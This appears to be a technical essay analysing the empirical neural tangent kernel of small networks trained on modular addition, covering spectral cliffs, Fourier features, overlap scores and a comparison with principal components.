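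Mohamadi and colleagues proved that the relabelling symmetry extends to training as a whole. Suppose we relabel the values of a, the values of b and the answers, each with its own permutation. Permuting the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ to match gives a network that behaves on the new table exactly as the original did on the old one. Independent random starting weights are equally likely before and after this permutation, and each gradient step preserves the correspondence. Training on a scrambled addition table therefore produces scrambled versions of the usual networks, with the same probabilities. Where the usual network has weights that follow a cosine, the scrambled version has the same weights in a different order. They also derive from this symmetry that a network that keeps its initial kernel must train on a constant fraction of the table to reach a low squared error on held-out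 data.

### What one could have predicted

The untrained kernel does predict a division of functions into those of a alone, those of b alone and those of both. At p = 29, the ratio of 31 to 2 means that a small change in W₁ alters the first two kinds about 15 times as easily as the third. The division persists through training, and Lin's overlap scores confirm that the first block still consists of functions of a and functions of b afterward. In a later version of her paper, she calls this block essentially "symmetry-protected" and checks other values of p mainly for the second block. That description fits the calculation better than her original suggestion does.

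The untrained network's kernel does not predict that the trained network will use waves. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so for a given p, every task starts from the same distribution of kernels. This includes the various modular tasks that Gromov found the same architecture groks, as well as a table of random answers, for which waves are useless. Someone who knows that the task is addition can reasonably expect cosines, since shifting a merely shifts the answer, but this follows from the labels and would be just as clear without the kernel.

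The kernel's eigenvalues also give no reason to expect the network to compute sums, because the sum modes have the same eigenvalue as every other function in the last row of the table. Because 29 is prime, those 784 functions divide into 28 families of equal size. Each family consists of the mean-zero functions of a + mb modulo 29 for one value of m from 1 to 28. The sum modes are the family with m = 1, and the difference modes are the family with m = 28, since 28 equals −1 modulo 29. The other 26 families would serve for tasks such as computing a + 2b.

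The correct output for an answer c is 1 where a + b = c and 0 elsewhere. Apart from its mean, this function lies entirely in the sum family and has no overlap with the 56 leading directions, because knowing only a or only b gives no information about the sum when all pairs are equally likely. The waves in a and b are useful only for building the sum modes. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures progress toward the sum modes by the share of the hidden activity's variation that lies in functions of a + b. For the untrained quadratic network with Gaussian weights, the share computed from the expected kernel of W₂ is 112/6,608, or 1.7 percent.

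No frequency has an advantage on average either. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) shows this for the weights of a related network, whose hidden units multiply their inputs instead of squaring a sum. When that network's starting weights are complex Gaussian, the initial coordinates at all frequencies have the same distribution.

### The kernel of an actual network

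These eigenvalues are for the kernel averaged over all possible starting weights, but a single network has only one set. The zeros in the kernel of W₁ are exact at any width because they come from the factor x · x′. The other entries fluctuate by an amount that shrinks like one over the square root of the width. With 512 hidden units, Gaussian weights, and an average over the 29 outputs like the one in Lin's spectra, an entry with expected value 1 typically deviates by about 0.1.

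Fluctuations of this size are far too small to remove the cliff. A rough calculation for W₁ puts the 56 eigenvalues around 31 with a standard deviation of about 2, and the other 784 between about 1 and 3. The wide gap also keeps the block's span almost fixed, so its overlap score with the full family of a should be about 27.9 out of 28 before any training. The kernel of W₂ is much noisier because it is a sum of only 512 terms, one per hidden unit. Each term has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so at least 329 of the kernel's 841 eigenvalues are zero.

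The 56 eigenvalues in the block are nearly equal, so the fluctuations determine the individual eigenvectors. The largest fluctuation arises because some numbers happen to start with larger weights in W₁, which raises the kernel between any two inputs that share such a number in the same position. The resulting eigenvectors tend to concentrate on a few numbers instead of oscillating across all of them. The random weights for 3 and 4 are no more alike than those for 3 and 17, so they don't make the eigenvectors vary smoothly from one number to the next.

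Restricting the kernel to the training pairs has a similar effect. When 70 percent of the table is used for training, each value of a occurs in about 20 pairs, give or take two or three, and functions concentrated on the more frequent values get larger eigenvalues. Random variation in the starting weights also gives some frequencies slightly larger amplitudes than others in any particular network, which could matter once training begins to amplify them.

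## A quadratic network before and after it generalizes

Before training, the 784 functions that depend on both numbers, including the sum modes, have the same eigenvalue on average. By the end of Lin's main run, 56 directions among these functions have larger eigenvalues than the rest, forming a second spectral cliff. These directions closely match the sum and difference modes. The untrained kernel has no such cliff, so the second cliff is much better evidence than the first that the kernel reflects something the network has learned.

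### The two cliffs after training

Lin trained the network with squared error and AdamW. The network fitted its training pairs while its accuracy on held-out pairs was still zero. Held-out accuracy then rose to 100 percent between about epoch 75 and epoch 100. Below are some of the overlap scores for the trained network's two blocks, out of a possible 28.

| Block | Family of a | Sum family | Random vectors |
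|---|---|---|---|
| First cliff | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second cliff | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

Lin reports that the first block also contains the family of b, and the second the difference family.

The two small scores are well below chance because each family has only 28 dimensions, so its scores over all 841 eigenvectors add up to exactly 28. The first cliff has 27.54 of the total for the family of a, which leaves 0.46 for all the other eigenvectors. The second cliff has 0.27 of that, but would have only about 0.03 if the 0.46 were spread evenly. Most of what the first cliff is missing from the family of a is therefore in the second cliff. The sum family is missing 1.47 from its own block, and only 0.13 of this is in the first cliff, so most of the rest is presumably further down the spectrum.

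In the runs at p = 19, 23 and 31, where Lin used 80, 75 and 65 percent of the table, the trained networks again had a second cliff as large as the first, with 36, 44 and 60 directions. These runs confirm the size of the blocks. The overlap scores in the table come from the single run at p = 29, although Lin says other seeds gave similar results.

### Putting Gromov's weights into the kernel

Lin gives both layerwise kernels in closed form but leaves open which properties of the weights produce the cliffs. Substituting Gromov's solution into her formulas answers most of that question. The kernel of W₁ is the one given earlier, and for W₂ it is

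K₂(x, x′) = Σ_k h_k(x)² h_k(x′)²,

where h_k(x) is again the value in hidden unit k before squaring.

Suppose that all the weights are cosines of amplitude 1, that the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and that every frequency has the same number of hidden units. The results below are averages over the phases, for one unit per frequency. Having more units per frequency multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor.

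Start with W₁. Averaged over the outputs, a squared output weight is ½. Averaged over the phases, the product h_k(x)h_k(x′) is

½cos(ω(a − a′)) + ½cos(ω(b − b′)).

Next, add up the frequencies. Write D(d) for the sum of cos(2πkd/p) over all of them, which is again the spike (p − 1)/2 at d = 0 and −½ elsewhere. The kernel of W₁ then becomes

K₁ = ½(p − 2)(δ(a, a′) + δ(b, b′)) + p δ(a, a′)δ(b, b′).

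This kernel has the same form as the untrained kernel, with different coefficients. Mean-zero functions of a alone or of b alone have the eigenvalue p(p − 2)/2 + p = p²/2, and all functions with mean zero along every row and column have the eigenvalue p. The second group includes the sum modes, so in this layer they have the same eigenvalue as the 728 functions in the group that are neither sum nor difference modes.

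For W₂, take the square of a hidden unit's value, which is a constant plus waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. When it is multiplied by its counterpart at x′ and averaged over the phases, the products of different waves vanish and each wave leaves a cosine:

K₂ = ½(p − 1) + ⅛[D(2(a − a′)) + D(2(b − b′))] + ½[D(a + b − a′ − b′) + D(a − b − a′ + b′)].

When K₂ is applied to a mean-zero function g of the sum a + b, only the term containing D(a + b − a′ − b′) contributes. Each value of the sum occurs p times on the grid, and D multiplies g by p/2, so the eigenvalue is ½ · p · p/2 = p²/4. The waves in a alone and in b alone have half the amplitude in the squared unit, so their eigenvalue is a quarter as large.

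| Functions | Number at p = 29 | From W₁ | From W₂ | Total | Total at p = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | p(p − 1) | p²(p − 1)/2 | p(p − 1)(p + 2)/2 | 12,586 |
| Of a alone or of b alone | 56 | p²/2 | p²/16 | 9p²/16 | 473 |
| Sum and difference modes | 56 | p | p²/4 | p²/4 + p | 239 |
| All the rest | 728 | p | 0 | p | 29 |

The calculation reproduces the sizes and order of the two blocks, and the single large eigenvalue at the top. Each frequency has only about 37 of the 512 hidden units, which is too few for the random phases to cancel completely. The eigenvalues within a block should therefore spread out somewhat, and neighboring blocks should mix a little. This would explain why part of the family of a appears in the second cliff.

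The second cliff comes entirely from W₂, so the full tangent kernel has no advantage for finding the learned part of this network over a simpler method, taking principal components of the hidden activity without subtracting the mean. The simpler method would reveal the same directions even more clearly. In the column for W₂, the sum and difference modes come directly after the constant, the modes in a and b follow with a quarter of the eigenvalue of the sum and difference modes, and all other eigenvalues are exactly zero.

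### The same function with different cliffs

The order of the two blocks also depends on the relative sizes of W₁ and W₂. If the cosines in W₁ have amplitude s and those in W₂ have amplitude t, the kernel of W₁ scales as s²t² and the kernel of W₂ as s⁴. The output scales as s²t, so enlarging W₁ and shrinking W₂ to keep s²t fixed leaves every output unchanged.

At p = 29, starting from equal amplitudes, multiplying W₁ by 1.17 and dividing W₂ by 1.17² doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the eigenvalues of the sum and difference modes larger than those of the modes in a and b. If W₁ is instead halved and W₂ multiplied by 4, the function is again unchanged, but the eigenvalues of the sum and difference modes are only 11 percent above those of the 728 remaining functions. Random variation between hidden units could then easily hide the second cliff.

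Training favors some balances between input and output weights over others. An ordinary penalty on the sum of squared weights selects the version in which each hidden unit's squared input weights sum to twice the total of its squared output weights. Since a unit has 2p input weights and p output weights, this is the equal-amplitude case used in the table. AdamW applies weight decay differently, so this balance is not guaranteed in Lin's network, though the order she observed is consistent with it. In general, the kernel's spectrum depends on both the function and an arbitrary choice of scale.

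### What the second cliff leaves undetermined

Changing the sign of every weight in W₂ reverses the sign of every output, so a network that answered every question correctly would now give the correct answer the lowest score. Its kernel would not change, because K₁ depends on products of two output weights and K₂ does not contain output weights. Both cliffs and all the overlap scores would therefore stay the same.

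The calculation does not use Gromov's condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃, which makes the waves peak at the correct answer. If the output phases φ₃ are random, the network no longer adds, but the kernel averaged over its outputs is exactly the same. The second cliff is therefore evidence that the hidden layer has produced waves in a + b, but not that the output layer combines them correctly.

Half of the block, the difference modes, is not useful for addition. Squaring a hidden unit produces a difference mode for every sum mode, with the same amplitude, and the output layer has to cancel the difference modes. A network trained to subtract would need the difference modes and have to cancel the sum modes. Gromov's solution extends to subtraction by replacing b with −b, which leaves the first-layer weights as cosines with random phases. The average kernel is therefore the same for both tasks, so one cannot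 tell from the two cliffs alone which task the network has learned.

A different task would produce different modes in the hidden layer. To compute a + 2b, for example, Gromov's method uses waves in b at twice the frequency of those in a, so the hidden layer would contain modes of a + 2b and a − 2b. The second cliff therefore narrows the 28 families of functions described earlier to two.

The second cliff also reflects how many frequencies the network uses. Suppose the same 14 units used only 7 of the 14 frequencies, with two units each. The modes in a and b would keep eigenvalues of at least 406, even at the unused frequencies, because most of their size comes from the one-hot inputs. The 56 directions in the first cliff therefore don't show how many frequencies the network uses. The eigenvalues of the sum and difference modes would drop to zero at the unused frequencies and double to about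 479 at the used ones. There would then be 84 directions besides the constant above the last gap, whereas Lin found 112. If the network adds with waves, as Gromov's analysis of the weights indicates, the 56 directions in the second cliff mean that it uses all 14 frequencies.

### Does training find Gromov's solution?

Mohamadi and colleagues dispute the assumption behind this calculation. They studied the same architecture and write in a one-sentence footnote, without measurements, that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution in their experience. They also trained differently from Gromov, adding a small penalty on the largest weight.

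They constructed another solution from Fourier modes that has exactly zero squared error. It needs 8p hidden units, or 232 at p = 29, and none of its weights exceeds 1 in magnitude. Lin's network, with 512 hidden units, is large enough for either kind of solution.

The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because Gromov claims only an approximate match and reports that the noise in the trained weights decreases with more data and longer training. The sum φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was closer to zero with AdamW, the optimizer Lin used, than with plain gradient descent. *Where Do Features Come From?*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that Fourier features also emerge in a network without biases trained on the full table modulo 71, with a penalty on squared weights. The finding that the weights are periodic therefore seems secure, but the exact arrangement of the phases is uncertain.

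We cannot tell from the kernel whether a trained network has learned Gromov's exact solution, because a network could depart from that solution and still have the same two cliffs. The eigenvalues in the table require one frequency per hidden unit and input phases spread evenly enough to cancel, whether the phases are random or carefully arranged.

### When the second cliff forms

Two versions of Lin's paper describe the same development with different emphases. In the February 2026 version, she stresses that the second cliff's eigenvalues jump when the network generalizes, while "nothing special happens" to the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors' alignment with the sum and difference modes is visible well before the transition and keeps improving after it. In the May 2026 version, she tracks the overlap between directions 57 to 112 and the sum family, and finds that it rises fastest near epoch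 75, when held-out accuracy starts to climb.

These descriptions are compatible, because a curve can rise smoothly and still be steepest at one point. The later version also describes the rise as smooth. The first comparison relied on heatmaps at several epochs, where a moderate change of speed is hard to see.

The 56 directions are chosen only by the rank of their eigenvalues, which may explain why the overlap and the eigenvalues change at different times. In the untrained kernel of W₁, random variation spreads the 784 lower eigenvalues between about 1 and 3. Suppose that training steadily raises the eigenvalues of the sum and difference modes. While they are inside this range, most of the 56 places go to other functions. Once they pass 3, these modes take nearly all the places and the overlap is close to its maximum, although there is hardly any gap between their eigenvalues and the rest.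 The gap widens as their eigenvalues keep growing, but the overlap can barely rise further. The actual kernel is more complicated, because it includes W₂ and the network also memorizes its training pairs, but the same order of events would be natural there.

Growing weights can make the later growth in the eigenvalues look abrupt. If all the weights grow by a factor of 1.5, the kernel's eigenvalues grow by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5. In a run with plain gradient descent, Gromov found that the norms of the weight matrices began to grow when grokking began. Uniform growth would also raise the first cliff, so it could explain part of a jump in the eigenvalues but not a new gap.

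It is also unclear what directions 57 to 112 mean before the second cliff exists. The numbering makes sense if the constant is number 0 and the first cliff occupies 1 to 56. At the end of training, a gap separates direction 112 from the next one. At the start, the eigenvalues continue without a break, so the cut after direction 112 is arbitrary, and the random starting weights determine which 56 directions fall in this range. Since the untrained kernel treats all relabelings alike, the expected overlap of these directions with the sum family is 56 × 28 / 784 = 2 out of 28.

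Lin could choose these 56 directions only because she knew how large the cliff would be at the end, and she could score them only because she knew about the sum modes. Like the usual progress measures, the curve therefore requires knowledge of the finished mechanism. A researcher could detect a gap without knowing either of these things, but the gap appears later. A researcher who knows the sum family could also avoid the arbitrary cut by dividing the average of vᵀKv over unit vectors v in the sum family by its average over the remaining functions. Based on the calculations for untrained and trained networks, this ratio should start at about 1 and end at about 8.

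Gromov tracked the weights directly with the inverse participation ratio. For each hidden unit, he took the Fourier transform of its input weights, scaled the result so that the squares summed to 1, and added up the fourth powers. The ratio is larger when the weights are concentrated on fewer frequencies. In a run with AdamW, the average ratio rose slowly from the start and faster during grokking. It kept rising quickly after held-out accuracy had reached 100 percent, then leveled off below the value for the exact solution. This agrees with Lin's finding that the alignment starts before the transition and continues after it. The ratio also does not depend on any cut in a spectrum.

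### How the rotation brings in the waves

To sort the first cliff by frequency, Lin used a graph Laplacian, the matrix L_a for which vᵀL_a v is the sum of squared differences in v between neighboring values of a, with 0 counting as the neighbor of p − 1. She restricted L_a to the 56 directions and computed its eigenvectors. The sum is 4 sin²(πk/p) for a wave in a of frequency k and norm 1, and zero for functions of b alone. The 28 eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are therefore the modes in b, and a second Laplacian for steps in b sorts them by frequency.

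For the second cliff, Lin took steps along the diagonals of the table. Moving from (a, b) to (a + 1, b + 1) leaves a − b unchanged, so the sum is zero for the difference modes. The same step raises a + b by 2, so the sum is 4 sin²(2πk/p) for the sum modes. At p = 29, that is about 3.99 for k = 7 but only 0.18 for k = 1 and 0.05 for k = 14. In the trained network, Lin found that the sum modes at k = 1 and k = 14 mixed with the difference modes. The separation was cleaner when she kept four more directions for the next stage, enough for the sines and cosines at both frequencies.

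As in the first cliff, the order of the numbers comes only from the Laplacian. Waves built on any other circular order of the 29 sums would lie in the sum family just as exactly. Lin acknowledges that she imposed smoothness on the inputs by hand, although her procedure does not require full knowledge of the Fourier features.

As a possible remedy, she suggests learning the neighbors from the kernel itself, treating two inputs as neighbors if their rows in the kernel matrix are similar. This would fail for the average kernel calculated above, because its entries depend only on whether two inputs have the same a, the same b, the same sum or the same difference. The rows for (3, 6) and (4, 6) are therefore exactly as similar as the rows for (3, 6) and (17, 6). Any preference for true neighbors would have to come from unequal use of the frequencies or from random variation.

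The trained kernel's symmetries nevertheless contain the structure of the addition table. Any relabeling of a and b that leaves the kernel unchanged must preserve the groupings of pairs by sum and by difference, or swap them. For p = 29, these relabelings are shifts of a, shifts of b, multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero number, changing the sign of b, and combinations of these. There are 29 × 29 × 28 × 2 = 47,096 of them, compared with about 8 × 10⁶¹ for the untrained kernel. In principle, a researcher could find the shifts among them and derive the waves from those shifts. The frequencies would still have no definite numbering, because multiplying both inputs by 2 leaves the kernel unchanged but turns a wave of frequency 1 into one of frequency 2.

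This structure is absent before training, so it comes from the labels. But the kernel's symmetries would not prove that the network's hidden units use cosines, because a network that grouped the pairs by sum and difference in some other way could have a kernel with the same symmetries.

### Gradient ascent on the inputs

Lin also tried to interpret the directions without comparing them with a list of known features. An eigenvector u assigns a score to a new input x through

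s(x) = Σ_i u_i K(x_i, x).

Lin started from a random input of 2p real numbers, rather than a pair of one-hot vectors, and repeatedly adjusted it to increase the score. For a direction matching a wave of frequency k in b, the final input had k peaks in the half that encodes b. Directions for a gave similar results in the other half. She concludes that someone unaware of the Fourier circuit could plausibly have discovered the waves this way.

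But she applied the test to directions that the Laplacian had already turned into waves. The averaged untrained kernel of W₁ makes it easy to see what the procedure does with them. Write the input as X_a for the first half and Y_b for the second, and let the direction be a mean-zero function g(b). Up to a constant factor, the score is

p Σ_b g(b)Y_b² + 2(Σ_a X_a)(Σ_b g(b)Y_b).

The first term is usually larger, and gradient ascent makes the entries Y_b grow fastest where g(b) is largest. If g is a wave with k peaks, the result has k peaks, and if g is a spike at b = 3, the result has a single peak at 3. The procedure reproduces the shape of the direction the researcher supplies, even when the network has learned nothing.

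The test would be more informative with unrotated eigenvectors from the second cliff. Periodic inputs would then have to come from the kernel, and their frequencies could be compared with those in the weights. But in a network that uses all frequencies about equally, the nearly equal eigenvalues within the block would probably produce eigenvectors that mix many waves, so a network with only a few key frequencies would be a better subject.

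## A transformer that uses only a few frequencies

At p = 29 the quadratic network uses all 14 frequencies, so its kernel blocks match complete Fourier families, and any other basis of the same functions would match them equally well. A trained transformer uses only a few frequencies. If the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel are waves at those frequencies and no others, we learn something specific about that network. In October 2025, *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* proposed testing the method on small transformers next, and Lin has since added a small transformer to her paper.

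The symmetry of the addition table cannot produce such a match. Multiplying a, b and the answer by the same nonzero number modulo 29 turns every correct sum into another correct sum, and waves of one frequency into waves of another. All 14 frequencies are therefore equivalent in the table, and a kernel that reflected only this symmetry would give them equal eigenvalues.

An untrained transformer doesn't favor any frequency either. It looks up both numbers in the same embedding matrix, and if its attention layer gives them equal weight, the neuron layer receives the sum of the two embeddings plus a constant. For independent random embeddings, the average inner product of these sums at two inputs is, apart from the constant, proportional to

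δ(a, a′) + δ(a, b′) + δ(b, a′) + δ(b, b′).

This kernel multiplies any function g(a) + g(b), where g has mean zero, by 2p, so all 28 independent functions of this form have the same eigenvalue. As in the quadratic network, random variation breaks this tie without favoring waves, so a trained network has to exceed the earlier baseline of 0.57 out of 4 for two chosen frequencies.

### The run with two key frequencies

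Lin used a smaller version of Nanda and colleagues' design. The network receives three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It uses vectors of length 64, four attention heads and 256 hidden neurons. She trained it on half of the 841 pairs with AdamW, strong weight decay and cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. The one-step formula for the tangent kernel still holds with this loss if the error is the predicted probability minus the target. But the regression formula for a fixed kernel assumes squared error, so the theory offers even less support here than it did for the quadratic network.

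After training, she took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix along the 29 numbers and measured the transform's size at each frequency. The key frequencies in this run were k = 1 and k = 12.

Lin attributes the large differences in scale between the network's layerwise kernels to its lack of LayerNorm, a step in most transformers that rescales each vector to a standard size. As in the quadratic network, these differences are partly arbitrary. Each neuron passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights and biases that feed the neurons and halving the weights that leave them changes the kernels' scales but not the output. This rescaling also leaves the eigenvectors of each layer's own kernel unchanged, which is a good reason to analyze the layers separately.

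She scored the eigenvectors against three sets of waves at the key frequencies. For the separate numbers, she used the combinations cos(ωa) + cos(ωb) and sin(ωa) + sin(ωb), which suit a network that uses one embedding for both positions. These are labeled the a and b modes in the table. With two frequencies, each set has four members, so a perfect score is 4.

| Weights | Eigenvectors | a and b modes | Sum modes | Difference modes |
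|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output matrices) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Neuron input, W_in | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Neuron output, W_out | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Neuron output, W_out | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 | 0.02 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Random vectors scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The scores near 3.9 are also far above the stricter baseline of 0.57, so these directions do pick out two of the 14 frequencies. The spectra supported the choice of five and nine eigenvectors. In each layer the eigenvalues dropped sharply after the fifth, and in W_out and the unembedding they dropped sharply again after the ninth. Four of the first five directions are waves, and the other is probably the constant function. Lin does not explain why the constant's eigenvalue is no longer much larger than the rest, as it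 was in the quadratic network.

The blocks follow the stages of the circuit. The attention layer and the input to the neurons carry mainly waves in each number separately. Sum modes appear in the hidden activations, where they rank second, and they rank first in the final vector, from which the network computes its answer.

The transformer's hidden layer points clearly to addition because difference modes are nearly absent. Its second block scores 3.94 with the sum modes and 0.01 with the difference modes. In the quadratic network, by contrast, the difference modes made up half of the second cliff, and a network that subtracted could have had the same kernel.

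### Four more seeds

Lin repeated the experiment with the next four seeds and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs. She kept one more eigenvector for the first block than the number of sines and cosines at the key frequencies, and one fewer for the second block than for the first. For a network with four key frequencies, the blocks have nine and eight eigenvectors.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
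|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Held-out accuracy | 96.9% | 67.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Maximum score | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Attention, first block: a and b modes | 6.65 | 5.03 | 3.73 | 4.65 |
| W_in, first block: a and b modes | 7.34 | 5.45 | 3.82 | 4.63 |
| W_out, first block: a and b modes | 7.28 | 5.33 | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| W_out, second block: sum modes | 4.35 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
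| Unembedding, first block: sum modes | 6.41 | 4.36 | 3.94 | 4.26 |
| Unembedding, second block: a and b modes | 6.90 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 3.62 |

The general pattern holds, but most of the scores are clearly lower than in the main run. Lin suspects that these networks had not finished training. As a share of the maximum, the scores for attention, W_in and the first unembedding block rank the four runs in the same order as held-out accuracy does. This gives Lin's explanation some support, but four runs are too few for strong evidence.

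Some of the low scores come from where the cut between the blocks falls. The network in run 3 answers every held-out pair correctly, yet its first W_out block scores only 2.92 out of 4 with the a and b modes, and it scores 1.00 with the sum modes. The second block scores 0.98 with the a and b modes and 2.70 with the sum modes. Eigenvectors of one kernel are orthogonal, so we can add the scores of the two blocks, which gives 3.90 for the a and b modes and 3.70 for the sum modes. Both sets of modes are therefore present almost in full. Roughly one sum mode has a larger eigenvalue than one of the a and b modes, so the cut puts each in the other's block.

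Run 4 is similar. Its first W_out block scores 3.72 out of 6 with the a and b modes, but also 2.01 with the sum modes and 0.08 with the difference modes. In total, 5.81 of the block's seven dimensions lie at the key frequencies, so in this run the kernel finds the frequencies better than it separates the stages of the circuit. In run 2, the least accurate network, the total is only 6.66 out of nine dimensions.

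### Choosing a cutoff without a gap

In the main run, a researcher could have read the block sizes off the spectrum without knowing anything about the network. The other seeds did not consistently develop sharp gaps. Lin took the block sizes from the number of key frequencies in the embedding, and without that number a researcher would have to guess them for any seed that lacked sharp gaps.

Guessing the wrong number of eigenvectors to keep can make the overlap score misleading. Keeping five in run 1, as in the main run, would limit the score to 5 out of 8 even if all five were perfect waves. Keeping fifty would avoid that limit but add dozens of directions that may be unrelated to the circuit, and the overlap score would not show this.

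When eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors can also mix, so that a single eigenvector combines several frequencies, or a sum mode with a wave in a and b.

For modular addition, a researcher can get around the problem by taking the Fourier transform of each eigenvector in turn and stopping when its power is no longer concentrated at a few frequencies. This works because the researcher already expects the features to be waves. In a network with unknown features, there would be no comparable test for where to stop, so the method depends much more on the gaps. Lin leaves when sharp gaps emerge for future work.

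### Two of the kernels are inner products of activations

Lin gives formulas for the kernels of the later layers, and they show how much of the result depends on gradients. Write r₁(x) for the vector of 64 numbers that enters the neuron layer at the equals sign, and h(x) for the 256 hidden activations. The matrix W_out turns the activations back into 64 numbers, which the network adds to r₁(x):

r₂(x) = r₁(x) + W_out h(x).

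This running total, to which each layer adds its output, is the residual stream. The logit for answer c is

f_c(x) = u_c · r₂(x),

where u_c is row c of the unembedding matrix.

The derivative of f_c with respect to u_c is just r₂(x), and the other rows of the unembedding matrix do not affect f_c. The kernel of the unembedding is therefore

K_U(x, x′) = r₂(x) · r₂(x′).

For W_out, the derivative of f_c with respect to the entry in row i and column m is the i-th entry of u_c times h_m(x). Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and summing over all entries gives

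K_out(x, x′) = |u_c|² h(x) · h(x′).

The factor |u_c|² depends on the answer but not on the inputs, so it changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Averaging over the answers only replaces this factor with another constant.

A matrix of inner products like these is a Gram matrix, and its eigenvectors are closely related to principal components. Put the hidden activations into a matrix H with one row per input, so that the kernel is HHᵀ up to a constant. Principal component analysis without subtracting the mean finds vectors v with HᵀHv = λv. The list Hv gives the value of that component at every input, and

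HHᵀ(Hv) = H(HᵀHv) = λHv.

So Hv is an eigenvector of the kernel. The same argument applies to r₂ and the unembedding.

In these two layers, as in W₂ of the quadratic network, the kernel's eigenfunctions are exactly the uncentered principal components of the activations. The last four rows of the main run's table therefore describe the activations, and a researcher could obtain them without computing gradients. These rows include all the high scores for the sum modes, the part of the result that best indicates addition.

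As with the quadratic network's second cliff, the scores do not show that the network reads the sum modes correctly. The formula for K_U does not contain the unembedding matrix, so replacing that matrix with random numbers would ruin the network's answers but leave the score at 3.97.

### Where gradients add something

The kernel of W_in contains more than activations. Let M be the product of the unembedding matrix and W_out, so that M_cm is the effect of neuron m on the logit for c. Let g_m(x) be 1 if the neuron is active at x and 0 if it is not. The chain rule gives

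K_in(x, x′) = [r₁(x) · r₁(x′)] × Σ_m M_cm² g_m(x) g_m(x′).

The first factor is the Gram matrix of the vectors entering the layer. The second counts the neurons that are active at both inputs, weighted by how strongly each affects the logit. Two inputs with similar vectors r₁ can therefore have a small kernel value if they activate different neurons, and a neuron with no effect on the output contributes nothing. Principal components of r₁ would not reflect either effect.

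In the main run, this extra information hardly changed the leading directions. The first block of W_in scores 3.89 with the a and b modes, the same waves we would expect in r₁ itself. The second factor is never negative, and its average is well above zero. For example, if every neuron is active on half of the inputs, two unrelated inputs share about a quarter of the neurons and identical inputs share half. Much of the factor then acts like a constant, which doesn't change the eigenvectors.

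The attention layer has the same structure. The kernel for its output matrices is the inner product of the attention heads' outputs at the two inputs, multiplied by the inner product of the logit's gradients with respect to r₁. The value matrices have a similar kernel, built from the attention-weighted embeddings. The gradients depend on which neurons are active, so the later layers influence these kernels too.

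The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found helps to explain why the a and b modes come first in these early layers, even though their network was larger. In each of its heads, the share of attention on a is approximately

½ + α(cos(ωa) − cos(ωb)),

plus a smaller sine term, with α around 0.27 in size. Suppose a head passes on the value cos(ωa) from the first number and cos(ωb) from the second. The weighted average is

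½(cos(ωa) + cos(ωb)) + α(cos(ωa) − cos(ωb))².

The square contains the product of the two cosines, so the head already produces some of the sum mode cos(ω(a + b)). The sum mode's squared size is only about a seventh that of the a and b mode in front. Two of the four heads shared a frequency and had nearly opposite values of α, so even this part mostly canceled between them.

In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this factorization into activations and gradients for any network whose weights enter by multiplying vectors, including recurrent networks and transformers. They study a larger kernel that covers all of a network's internal activations as well as its outputs. The kernel is built around the Gram matrix of the vectors that the weights multiply. The rest of the kernel describes how a change at one point propagates through the network,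 and it can strongly alter which directions have large eigenvalues. They also checked the factorization on pretrained Pythia language models with up to 410 million parameters.

Their result shows when the kernel could outperform principal components. The two methods should find nearly the same patterns if the later layers propagate all directions about equally, but they can differ considerably if some directions affect the output far more than others. A one-layer transformer leaves little room for such differences, since only the kernels of its earlier weight matrices involve an input-dependent gradient factor.

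### What the weights show directly

Lin took the key frequencies from the embedding and then scored the kernel against them. In the main run, a Fourier transform of the eigenvectors in each leading block would also have revealed both frequencies, because nearly all of the block apart from the constant lies at k = 1 and k = 12. The embedding gives the same answer with far less work.

However, the embedding can be a misleading guide to which frequencies the later layers use. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding had appreciable size at six frequencies, but the later layers used only five. An unused frequency would lower the overlap scores in those layers, because it raises the maximum without contributing any sum modes. This may have happened in some of Lin's less successful runs, but we can't tell from her scores alone.

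Either the kernel of a later layer or the weights could help exclude an unused frequency. For their other seeds, Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies by taking the Fourier transform of M, the map from neurons to logits, along the possible answers. M shows which frequencies the network's output can contain, and computing it doesn't require running the network on any inputs.

A researcher who did not expect waves could still find them without computing gradients. A singular value decomposition of the embedding matrix, which finds its main patterns over the 29 numbers, would return waves at the two key frequencies or mixtures of them. For this network, the kernel has no clear advantage over such methods.

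### The kernel against principal components in Gemma

The best evidence for such an advantage comes from Lin's test of the method on a larger model, Google's pretrained language model Gemma-3-270M, which has 270 million parameters. Using short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, she approximated the leading kernel directions of the model's layers. She then checked whether any direction separated passages by a grammatical feature, such as whether the next word was a noun or a past-tense verb. For comparison, she checked the same number of principal components of the model's activations.

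For each feature, Lin compared the best kernel direction with the best principal component by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the feature scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The kernel direction did better on 13 of 14 features.

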